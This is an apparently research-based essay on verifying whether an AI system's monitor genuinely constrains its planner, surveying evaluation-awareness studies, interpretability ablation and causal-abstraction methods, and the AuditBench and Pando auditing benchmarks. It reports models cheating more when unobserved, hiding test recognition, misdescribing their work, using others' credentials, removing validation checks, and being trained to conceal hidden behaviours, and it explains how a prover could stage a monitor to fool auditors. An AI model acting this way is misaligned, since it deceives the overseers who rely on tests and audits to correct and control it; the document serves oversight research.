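The most direct way to find out whether a model behaves differently when tested is to tell it that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice did this with a task that offers a planted opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result tentative, because it came from a few days' work on one task, chosen because it had seemed the most telling. If it holds up, 100 test runs would almost certainly catch Fable 5.2 cheating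 at least once even if it recognised the test, but they would underestimate its usual rate of cheating by a factor of about five.

Older models change their behaviour too, at least on simpler questions. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues in which ten models chose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. How often they followed the rule differed by an average of 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on whether the researchers told them their answers might be monitored.

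OpenAI got a result in the opposite direction. In a study that Infobae describes, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations from the logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions.

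Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately. Still, their study suggests that recognizing a test doesn't always make a system look better. A model that mistakes a warning for a trick may fail a test that its monitor would have passed in real use, so a failure is weaker evidence of staging.

A staged division would need only one system that could both recognise a test and act on that recognition, though some researchers doubt that recognition matters much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when a reasoning model remarks that it is being tested, the remark has little effect on what it does. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on the recognition are separate abilities. The paper mentions an outside evaluator that refused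 to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The refusal was reasonable, since a score would have looked more informative than it was.

OpenAI combines fixed tests with observation of real use and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour. Infobae reports that these agents have caught models using other people's credentials and removing validation checks that blocked their progress. The agents are good at finding routes that a human examiner would miss. But as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* points out, their results depend on their access and resources, and don't show how often a fault occurs in real use. OpenAI also tries to build tests from real conversations, but acknowledges that models can notice inconsistencies even in those, and that a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models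 may look artificial to the next.

### Arguments within one model's text

Some models appear to contain a division that anyone can read, because the long chain of thought that a reasoning model writes often sounds like several people arguing. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) investigated whether these arguments help.

They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other fields to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four kinds of conversational behaviour in the output: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, bringing perspectives into conflict and reconciling them. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same base, DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions, 21.3 points more likely to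 shift perspective and 19.1 points more likely to reconcile views. The comparison adjusts for the greater length of DeepSeek-R1's text.

The judge then estimated how many voices each chain of thought contained, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each voice, described its expertise and assigned every word to one of the voices. In a chemistry problem it found five voices, including a sceptical verifier. In a sentence-rewriting task it found seven, one of which objected when another added an idea that was not in the original.

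To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned words to the right person 82% of the time with two speakers, and 69% with four. This is good evidence that the judge can tell real people apart. But a model's chain of thought has no true number of speakers to check the estimates against, and the judge would presumably also find several voices in a play by one author.

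Kim and colleagues also intervened in a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate patterns called features. Among 32,768 features, they chose one that is active when a speaker expresses surprise with words such as "Oh!". They added that feature to the model's activations while it solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, and accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. All four conversational behaviours became more frequent, as did checking answers and abandoning failed approaches. Subtracting the feature reduced accuracy to 23.8%. Adding randomly chosen conversational features also helped, but much less.

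In a last set of experiments, they trained small models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. They rewarded only accuracy and correct formatting. One model's accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 steps, and self-questioning and conflict between perspectives became more common although neither was directly rewarded. By step 120 the judge found two personas, which referred to themselves as "we". Models first trained on written dialogues also learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. In one pair, the dialogue-trained model had reached 38% accuracy after 40 steps, compared with 28% for the monologue-trained model.

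So the disagreement is probably useful, because a good objection makes the right answer more likely. But an objection can't block an answer. When DeepSeek-R1 writes one, the same weights generate the next sentence, which can accept the objection, answer it or ignore it.

The experiments also lack the kind of conflict a verifier needs. Training rewarded correct answers and every voice served that goal, so no objection could block something that would have benefited the rest of the model. If anything, the intervention fits a single process, since adding one feature made the model question, disagree and reconcile more often. That isn't proof, because one signal could also activate separate parts. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether such text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

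A developer could give the Critic's line real power by writing a program that blocks any action unless that line approves it. The program would then enforce the veto, and an engineer could test it like any other gateway, but the same weights would still produce both the proposal and the judgement on it. A verifier can also measure how much influence the Critic has by inserting an objection into the text and seeing whether the model changes course. To show that the Critic binds the Planner, the objection would have to change the model's course even when the rest of the system has a strong reason to continue.

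### Asking the system about itself

Asking the system whether it has a monitor, and whether the monitor can stop it, provides little evidence about whether its division is genuine. The answer may only repeat claims from its training text or from instructions that the company wrote. Even a system with good information about its own structure could give the same answer whether its division was genuine or staged, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

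Research gives some support for trusting a model's stated reasoning to some extent. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8's written reasoning is a good reflection of what it goes on to do. In OpenAI's study of warnings, the models' success varied widely with their written guesses about the purpose of the test, so the guesses were informative.

But models don't always mention it when they recognize a test. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this model did better than its predecessor on a measure of how often it mentions being tested, although further analysis suggested that it can often tell tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5's awareness of tests is significant and "not always verbalized". A verifier who counted only the written remarks would have underestimated how often these models recognize tests.

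A system's account can be false as well as incomplete. When peralice first ran Fable 5.2 through a wider set of tasks, the model seemed so honest that the few runs marked as cheating looked like grading errors. But a comparison with its code showed that the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers, and the difference mattered. An outsider who asks a system about its internal structure usually has nothing like the code to check the answer against.

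A system's admission of a weakness is more useful than a reassurance because the verifier can test it without trusting the system. If a system reports that its monitor never checks files written after midnight, the verifier can plant a violation just after midnight and see whether anything stops it.

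## Tests of whether two functions are separate inside a network

When a system plans an action and then objects to it, its behaviour doesn't show whether the same part of the network did both. A verifier with white-box access can look for a boundary between the two functions by tracing the connections between neurons, the small computing units that make up the network's layers. The verifier can also record which neurons are active during which tasks, or disable some of them and see which abilities the network loses. Disabling neurons gives the strongest evidence of the three, because it shows what an ability depends on.

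### Connections and active neurons

Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two neurons. If a planner and a monitor were separate, one might expect two groups of neurons with strong connections within each group and weak ones between them.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes a search for groups of neurons that are connected more strongly to each other than to the rest of the network. The researchers pruned small image-classifying networks by deleting 90% of their connections, then used an algorithm to divide each network's neurons into four groups, keeping as much connection strength as possible within the groups. For comparison, they shuffled each network's weights 320 times and divided each shuffled version in the same way. Many of the trained networks were more modular than all 320 of their shuffled versions.

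The separation was weak and varied with the training data. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing had more separate groups than their shuffled versions, but only seven of ten trained on handwritten digits did, and one of ten trained on photographs. Even in the clothing networks, about 47% of a typical group's connection strength led outside the group, compared with 50% after shuffling. The paper describes the trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

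A developer can also produce grouped wiring on purpose. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) gave each neuron a random tag before training, then strengthened the connections between neurons with the same tag and weakened the rest. The trained networks were more clustered and only slightly less accurate. The tags were unrelated to any function, so a prover could use the same method to make one process look like two.

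Nor does honest grouping guarantee that the groups do different things. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that "modularity" means something different in graph theory, the mathematics of connected points, than it does in engineering. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, measured the gap. They built a network from two halves of 100 neurons and showed each half a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit or the other, depending on whether both were odd or both even, so the halves needed to exchange only one bit of information. A standard measure of modular wiring, Q, takes a simple form in this network:

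Q = ½ × (1 − p) ÷ (1 + p)

p is the fraction of possible connections between the halves that are present. Q runs from 0, when every neuron connects to every other, to 0.5, when the halves don't connect at all. At a Q of 0.35, where p is about 18%, the halves could still show little or no specialisation in their own digits. On two of Béna and Goodman's three measures, specialisation began to rise only when p fell below 1%, or fewer than 100 connections in each direction.

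Recording which neurons are active has a different weakness. If a neuron is active whenever the monitor objects, information about the objection reaches that neuron, but the veto may not depend on it. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained ten networks to watch a noisy display and report either its motion or its colour. In each network, they found the single direction of activity that best predicted the motion. It accounted for 77% of the variation, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A verifier could likewise find an objection signal in a system that doesn't use it.

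### Disabling one part at a time

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem in studying brains. Suppose an injury leaves a patient able to recognise objects but not faces. The two abilities might use separate parts of the brain, or recognising faces might be harder, so that any injury affects it first. If a second patient with damage elsewhere can recognise faces but not objects, difficulty is an unlikely explanation. This pattern is called a double dissociation. A verifier needs one too, because a veto might be so delicate that almost any damage to the network would break it.

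Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested whether networks are divided by function rather than by wiring. They froze a trained network's weights and trained a mask that selects only the weights needed for one task. Inverting the mask removes those weights and shows what the network can do without them. They masked weights rather than neurons because two functions can use different weights but share a neuron that only passes signals along.

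In one experiment, a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers. When researchers removed the weights needed for the first sum, accuracy on it fell from 100% to 2%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 100%. Removing the weights for the second sum cut its accuracy to 2% and left the first at 99%. This is an almost perfect double dissociation, but the network had learned the same addition twice. A planner and monitor that had learned the same judgement twice would also pass this test, as would two copies of one model.

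Béna and Goodman note that masks can uncover capable subnetworks even in networks with random, untrained weights. A mask search with enough freedom might therefore find a "monitor" in a network that has none, so the verifier has to know what the same search finds in networks without one.

### Functions that share the same neurons

Two functions can use all the same neurons and still be separable, because each can depend on a different combination of the neurons' activities. Suppose a network has two neurons with activities x and y, its planner uses x + y, and its monitor uses x − y. Disabling either neuron harms both functions, but a verifier can disable only the planner by setting x + y to zero and leaving x − y unchanged.

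Saha and colleagues search for such boundaries at three levels. At the unit level, each function must have its own neurons. At the orthogonal level, they may first rotate the network's activity, as in the example, where the two functions use directions at right angles. At the linear level, they may also stretch and skew the activity, within limits, so the directions can meet at other angles. Every division at one level also counts as a division at the next.

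The method learns a matrix Q (unrelated to the wiring measure above) that converts the network's activity h into new coordinates:

z = Qh = [z₁, z₂, z_rest]

Training adjusts Q so that a simple readout can perform task 1 from z₁ alone and task 2 from z₂ alone. The remaining coordinates hold everything else. To disable the part for task 1, the researchers set z₁ to zero, convert the result back to ordinary activity with the inverse of Q, and let the network continue. They repeat this at every time step and measure accuracy on new trials.

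They summarise the result in a double-dissociation index:

index = max(0, min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂))

S₁ and S₂ are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own part is disabled, and C₁ and C₂ are the drops when the other task's part is disabled. Using the smaller of S₁ and S₂ and the larger of C₁ and C₂ prevents one strong result from making up for a weak one.

In the motion and colour networks, intact accuracy was 87.2% on both tasks. Disabling the motion part lowered motion accuracy to 50.8% and colour accuracy to 83.6%. Disabling the colour part lowered colour accuracy to 55.8% and motion accuracy to 84.6%. The intended falls are 0.364 and 0.314, the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026, and the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. This is better than it looks, because each task has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50% and the index could hardly exceed 0.37. The separation appeared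 only at the linear level, and the index stayed near zero for neurons and rotations.

The main results come from networks that learned 11 tasks at once. Saha and colleagues compared two of the tasks that have no computation in common, pointing away from a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They used two types of network, one whose neurons apply the tanh function to their input, which levels off at both ends, and one whose neurons apply softplus, which can keep rising. Earlier research had found specialised neurons in softplus networks and concluded that tanh networks lacked modular structure.

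| Level of the search | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A verifier who looked only at neurons would have concluded that the tanh networks had no separation. Even a better search for groups of neurons reached only 0.08.

Saha and colleagues tested whether the method is so flexible that it creates the separation it reports. In the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009 on average, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010, compared with 0.261 for the real ones. The method also found little separation, as it should, when one task contained the other or the two shared their main computation. The best index in those cases was 0.05, even after the researchers chose the most favourable settings. This last result is worrying for the use of monitors,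 because judging whether a plan is dangerous probably requires much of the same understanding as making one.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. The tests on these models mostly measured retrieval, although the paper's abstract says that content and style separate under ablation in vision models, as do grammar and meaning in language models. For each image, the researchers found its nearest neighbours in the "content" coordinates and counted how many showed the same scene, then did the same for style. In one vision model, Swin-Base, style coordinates found same-style images about 16 times as often as content coordinates did. After a search at the unit level, the ratio was only 1.1. Language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters gave a similar pattern. These results show that information about the two properties lies along different directions, but not that the model would lose one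 ability and keep the other. Saha and colleagues name testing this as a next step.

### Testing a claimed monitor

Suppose a company says that its monitor and planner occupy different sets of directions in the middle layers of a network. The verifier prepares 100 violations that the monitor should stop, 100 harmless actions and a set of ordinary tasks. The verifier then measures how many violations the intact system stops and how many tasks it completes.

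The verifier then disables the monitor and measures both again. A good way to disable it is to replace its activity with the average over many ordinary inputs, since setting it to zero may give the other parts values they don't normally receive. Next, the verifier restores the monitor and disables the planner. The system can no longer propose actions, so the verifier supplies the ready-made violations.

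In the last test, the verifier copies the monitor's activity at the moment it flags a violation, then pastes that activity into the network during a harmless action. If the action stops, the copied activity is enough to stop it, which disabling the monitor cannot show. As a control, the verifier also pastes in the monitor's activity from a different harmless action.

The invented percentages below are for three systems that behave identically until someone intervenes.

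| Intervention and measure | Genuine | Decorative | Entangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: violations stopped | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| None: tasks completed | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Monitor disabled: violations stopped | 4 | 93 | 10 |
| Monitor disabled: tasks completed | 79 | 80 | 35 |
| Planner disabled: violations stopped | 91 | 8 | 40 |
| Planner disabled: tasks completed | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| "Object" state transplanted: harmless actions stopped | 88 | 4 | 52 |
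| Control transplant: harmless actions stopped | 3 | 3 | 45 |

For the genuine monitor, the intended falls are 0.90 for vetoes and 0.74 for tasks, and the larger side effect is 0.03, so the index is 0.71. The entangled monitor scores 0.17, and the decorative one scores zero.

In the decorative system, the planner decides which actions to drop, and the monitor only writes the objections. Disabling the monitor removes the objections, but the planner still drops the same actions. A verifier therefore has to measure whether the actions happen. One who counted written objections would see them fall from 94% to almost nothing and might conclude that the monitor was genuine.

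The entangled monitor stops violations as effectively as the genuine one, and the company may have built it in good faith. But it shares so much with the planner that damage to either harms both. The transplant appears to work in half the cases, but the control shows that almost any foreign activity stops the system. The company can't call this monitor separate, and retraining the planner might change it unintentionally.

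### When other parts compensate

These tests assume that removing one part of a network doesn't change how the rest behaves, but often it does. Later layers receive different input and may take over some of the missing part's work, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. Some training methods, such as dropout, encourage this. Dropout silences random neurons during training so that the network learns not to rely on a few of them.

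Self-repair can make a genuine monitor appear to have no effect. Suppose that two parts of a network can each stop 90% of violations alone, and the second acts only when the first does not. Disabling either one changes almost nothing, so a verifier who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Disabling both would show that they do, but a network with 100 candidate parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three to test. The transplant test is more practical here, because pasting in the "object" state would still stop harmless actions.

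Compensation by other neurons can also make an entangled monitor look separate. If the monitor's neurons do part of the planning, disabling them should reduce the share of tasks completed. But if other neurons take over that work, the share may fall only from 80% to 78%, and the verifier will record a clean separation. To prevent this compensation, the verifier can hold the other parts' activity at its pre-intervention values and measure what the disabled part contributed directly. That makes the network's state more artificial, so it is best to report results with and without this step.

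### Training functions into designated parts

The tests are easier to interpret when the developer decides in advance where each function will go. In ordinary training, every example can change any weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks parts of the gradient, the calculation of how to change each weight to reduce the error, so that chosen examples change only a designated part of the network.

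In their simplest experiment, the researchers trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0–4 to the top half of those numbers and 5–9 to the bottom half. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder, called a certificate, to reconstruct every digit from the bottom half alone. It could reproduce 5–9, but for 0–4 it produced nearly the same image every time. An outsider could repeat this check, but a certificate's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a more powerful decoder might find it.

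Another of their experiments comes closer to a division between behaviours. An agent moved around a small grid and was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The training process had access to the outcome in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares were under observation. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid the ghost when observed and to seek a nearby ghost otherwise. Gradient routing put the two behaviours into separate modules, so the researchers could switch the ghost module off. The agent then headed for diamonds even when unobserved. With 5% of squares under observation, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation.

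Deleting part of a network can damage its other functions more than their separation would suggest. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words about virology to one region of a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting that region increased the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 1.69 on text about dangerous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. A verifier who stopped there would have seen no separation. After brief retraining, which included two of the biology texts, the increases were 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on web text. Most of the damage was therefore easy to repair, but the loss of biology was somewhat more lasting.

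*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method and used it to try to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The model had to be retrained on 92 million tokens, or pieces of text, about biology to recover what it had lost. It needed only 13 million after RMU, a common method that scrambles a finished model's knowledge without cutting out any part of the model. A model trained without biology and the subjects closest to it also needed 92 million. The improved method used about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. In separate tests on models of 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the targeted knowledge leaked into the other weights as the models grew. All the models tested were tiny by current standards.

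Both methods require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from finished mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Jin and colleagues add new experts, train dangerous knowledge into them, and then delete them. In Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model, deleting the experts lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed general-knowledge scores by less than 3 points. But some dangerous knowledge stayed in the original experts and in weights that the method never updates, so they finish with a light round of RMU.

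None of these experiments trained a monitor. A developer could train one by routing examples of objections to one part of the network and naming that part before the verifier begins testing. A separation specified in advance is better evidence than one found afterwards, because the verifier tests a single claim instead of searching thousands of possible divisions, several of which might fit the data equally well. However, routing controls where a network learns, and information can still flow between the parts when it runs. A monitor has to read the planner's work, so some connection must remain, and the planner might learn to influence the monitor through it.

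The prover also controls the training, so if it knows how the verifier will disable the monitor, it can include runs with the monitor disabled that way and train the network to produce the numbers in the "genuine" column. The verifier should therefore choose for itself how to disable each part and not announce the method beforehand.

### What a clean dissociation leaves open

A monitor can be separate from the planner and still be subordinate to it. Suppose the planner can suppress the monitor's objections but does so only when an action matters to its goal. The system's results on ordinary planted violations would then match the "genuine" column of the table. To detect the suppression, a verifier has to repeat the transplant on the actions that matter most to the planner's goal. If the "object" state stops 88% of harmless actions but only 10% of actions that serve that goal, the planner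 can override the monitor. The verifier therefore needs to know the planner's goal, which is hard to determine when the system is more capable than its examiners.

The planner may also be able to send actions through a channel the monitor never reads, and disabling parts of a network does not test for this.

Finally, the result holds only for the weights that were tested. After the cleanup, Jin and colleagues put the special experts back into Qwen3.5, gave the recombined model 250 million tokens of ordinary training, and then deleted the experts again. The model's score on the biology test without them rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, although the training did not aim to restore that knowledge. For a model treated with RMU alone, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. A boundary between a planner and a monitor could weaken in the same way, so a verifier would need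 to repeat its tests after every update.

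## How reliable outside audits of a network's internals are

Tests that disable or transplant a monitor start from a claim about where in the network the monitor is. A company can make this claim with a diagram in which the planner proposes an action, the monitor checks it, and the action goes ahead only if the monitor approves. But a network contains only numbers, and someone has to decide which of them count as the planner and which as the monitor. A bad choice can make the diagram seem to fit the network when it doesn't.

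### What it means for a network to match a diagram

Researchers use a theory called causal abstraction to judge diagrams of a network's internals. Under this theory, a network implements a diagram if changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the matching part of the diagram.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example, a diagram with four inputs that are each 0 or 1. One box checks whether the first two inputs are equal, another checks whether the last two are equal, and a final box checks whether those two answers agree. For the input 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs are equal, so the answers agree and the result is "yes".

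In the small network matched to this diagram, the first two hidden neurons compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, replacing any negative result with zero, so their values are the same only when the first two inputs are equal. These two neurons correspond to the first box. Another two neurons do the same for the last two inputs, and later layers compare the pairs.

Correct answers alone don't show that the network works as diagrammed, because it might reach them another way. An interchange intervention tests this by copying activity from one run into another. An auditor runs the network on 1, 0, 0, 0 and records the values of the first two neurons, then runs it on 1, 1, 0, 0 with those neurons set to the recorded values. In the diagram, this changes the first box to "unequal" and leaves the second at "equal", so the final answer should change to "no". The network's answer also changes to "no".

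Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that turn out as the diagram predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats a score of 100% as an exact match between network and diagram, and a lower score as an approximate match. The transplant test for monitors is also an interchange intervention, because it puts the monitor's state during a violation into a run with a harmless action, and the company's diagram predicts that this will stop the action.

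### How a flexible map can invent a division

In the small example, each box has its own neurons. Larger networks usually spread information across many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activity into new coordinates. They make the swap in those coordinates and then convert back. The matrix that Saha and colleagues used to separate functions is a linear alignment map, but causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones.

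Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible map. They proved that any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- Every layer could produce any output, given the right activity.
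- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

They acknowledge that some networks lose information between layers or can't produce every output, but argue that the assumptions are reasonable for language models.

A powerful enough map can do the reasoning that the diagram attributes to the network, which makes the proof easier to believe. Since a layer's activity identifies the input exactly, the map can work out which inputs are involved in a swap, calculate the algorithm's answer, and insert activity that makes the network give that answer.

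A serious problem for a verifier is that two conflicting diagrams can both score 100% on the same network if both predict the system's ordinary behaviour. For example, one diagram may show a monitor that can stop the planner, while the other shows a planner that decides alone and a monitor that only comments.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm has one inner step, which records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the swaps reached 100% accuracy even in models that still had random weights and couldn't do the task. A linear map came close to 100% only in a fully trained model.

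The flexible maps had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the sentences used to fit the maps. This weakness helps verifiers, because a map that has memorised its examples is likely to fail on new ones.

Allowing only linear maps removes much, but not all, of the danger. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

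Suppose the added neuron, g, is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, while the verb direction, n, is −1 for singular and positive for plural. Rotating the two by 45 degrees gives new coordinates, which apart from a constant factor are

u = n + g  and  w = n − g

For a sentence about one man, u is −4 and w is 2, and for a sentence about one woman, u is 2. If a researcher swaps the woman's u into the man's sentence and converts back, n becomes (2 + 2) ÷ 2 = 2, and the model writes a plural verb. The swap makes it look as though gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, even though the model never uses the neuron.

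The researchers used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to find such "parasite features" in real models, on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that high accuracy on swaps is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a feature.

The same illusion could easily make a network appear to have a monitor. A capable planner probably has one direction that registers danger and another that makes it drop a plan. A map could combine the two into a "monitor" that passes the transplant test, even if danger never affects the planner's decision. A verifier can guard against this by disabling only the part of the mapped direction that registers danger. If the vetoes continue as before, that part probably wasn't causing them, unless another part of the network has compensated.

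### Who should choose the map

A prover that chooses the map can show a division that isn't there, so the verifier has to decide which maps are allowed before anyone searches for a match. The prover should first commit to a diagram and say which layers contain the monitor and how many coordinates it occupies. The verifier should then limit how complex the map may be, fit it on the verifier's own examples, and test it on kinds of violation left out of the fitting. For example, a map fitted on examples of customer records being stolen should still work on unauthorised payments.

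The verifier should also run the search on networks that have no monitor, such as a copy with random weights or a trained model that nobody taught to object, as with a search for masks. It should also test a rival diagram in which the planner decides alone. If the rival is right, transplanting an objection will change nothing, so the two diagrams can't both be right under one fixed map.

These rules could reject a genuine monitor, because some networks store information non-linearly and the test allows only linear maps. The dilemma in the 2025 paper's title is that a simple map may miss real structure, while a complex one may suggest structure that isn't there. When a company wants permission to rely on a monitor, rejecting a genuine one is usually safer than accepting a staged one, because the company can still offer other evidence or rebuild the monitor in a form that is easier to test.

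Philosophers met an older version of this problem when they asked what it takes for a brain to run a program. On one early view, a brain runs a program if some mapping takes the brain's states to the program's states. Geiger and colleagues recount critics' argument that this view makes it trivial to claim that a brain runs a program. They suggest that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach questions about which mappings to allow. Testing a mapping on new kinds of violation follows the same idea.

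### Audits with a known answer

Good rules make an audit fairer, but they don't show how often it gets the right answer. To measure that, researchers train a hidden trait into a model and score auditors on whether they find it. Such a model is called a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology labs.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using a stronger method for half of them.

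An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its secret. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools and ran 16 audits with each set on every model.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using only ordinary chat. The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. The agent's success rate was highest, at 58.0%, when the audited model continued raw text instead of answering a question. It was 53.2% when the audited model wrote the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6% when it continued an answer whose opening words had been chosen for it.

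White-box tools, which read or alter activations, gave mixed results. On models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools scored three to four percentage points lower than chat alone.

The black-box tools seem to have done well partly because training leaves traces in a model's text. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the secret. The white-box tools often produced relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. In a model that cheated on coding tests, one tool pointed to features for programming-competition input and output formats, but the agent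 kept asking general questions about code. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to admit to faults they didn't have. A more capable investigator might use the same tools better.

The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had been trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

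Suppose audits found staged divisions as often as they found these secrets, and never raised a false alarm. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits on the easiest group. At that rate, a clean audit would have a likelihood ratio of about 7.5 (1 ÷ 0.134), raising a verifier's confidence that a division is genuine from 50% to 88%. At a success rate of 22.2%, the ratio would be about 1.3 and confidence would rise to only 56%. A verifier rarely knows which group a real system resembles.

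Even these figures overstate how reliable the audits are, because a real auditor with ten guesses would still have to find out which one was right. Every model in AuditBench also had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none.

### When a model's explanation can't be trusted

An internal tool may also get credit for something that the model would have revealed if asked. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder. They prove that a tool can improve the best possible predictions of a model's decisions by no more than

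√(I ÷ 2)

Here, I is the information the tool's output adds about those decisions beyond what the auditor already has from example decisions and the model's own explanation. If I is zero, the tool can't help.

To separate the two sources of information, researchers trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions. Each version followed a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might depend on the level of oversight and whether logging was on. A third of the models learned to explain their rule faithfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts.

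An AI investigator saw 10 of a model's decisions, usually with one extra source of evidence, and predicted the other 90. Its average accuracy was as follows.

| Extra evidence | Faithful explanation | No explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
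| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

When models explained themselves faithfully, their explanations were the best evidence. When the explanations were misleading, the investigator did slightly worse than with no extra evidence. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision, was almost equally useful in all three cases. This makes it attractive to a verifier who can't tell whether a system is honest. But it added only about four to six points, and for rules with four facts every method scored between 57% and 61%, not much better than guessing.

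Relevance patching was better at finding which facts a model used than at recovering the exact rule. Finding those facts could help a verifier test whether a monitor judges independently. If the monitor's verdict depends strongly on what the planner is likely to gain, the verifier has found a problem without knowing the whole rule.

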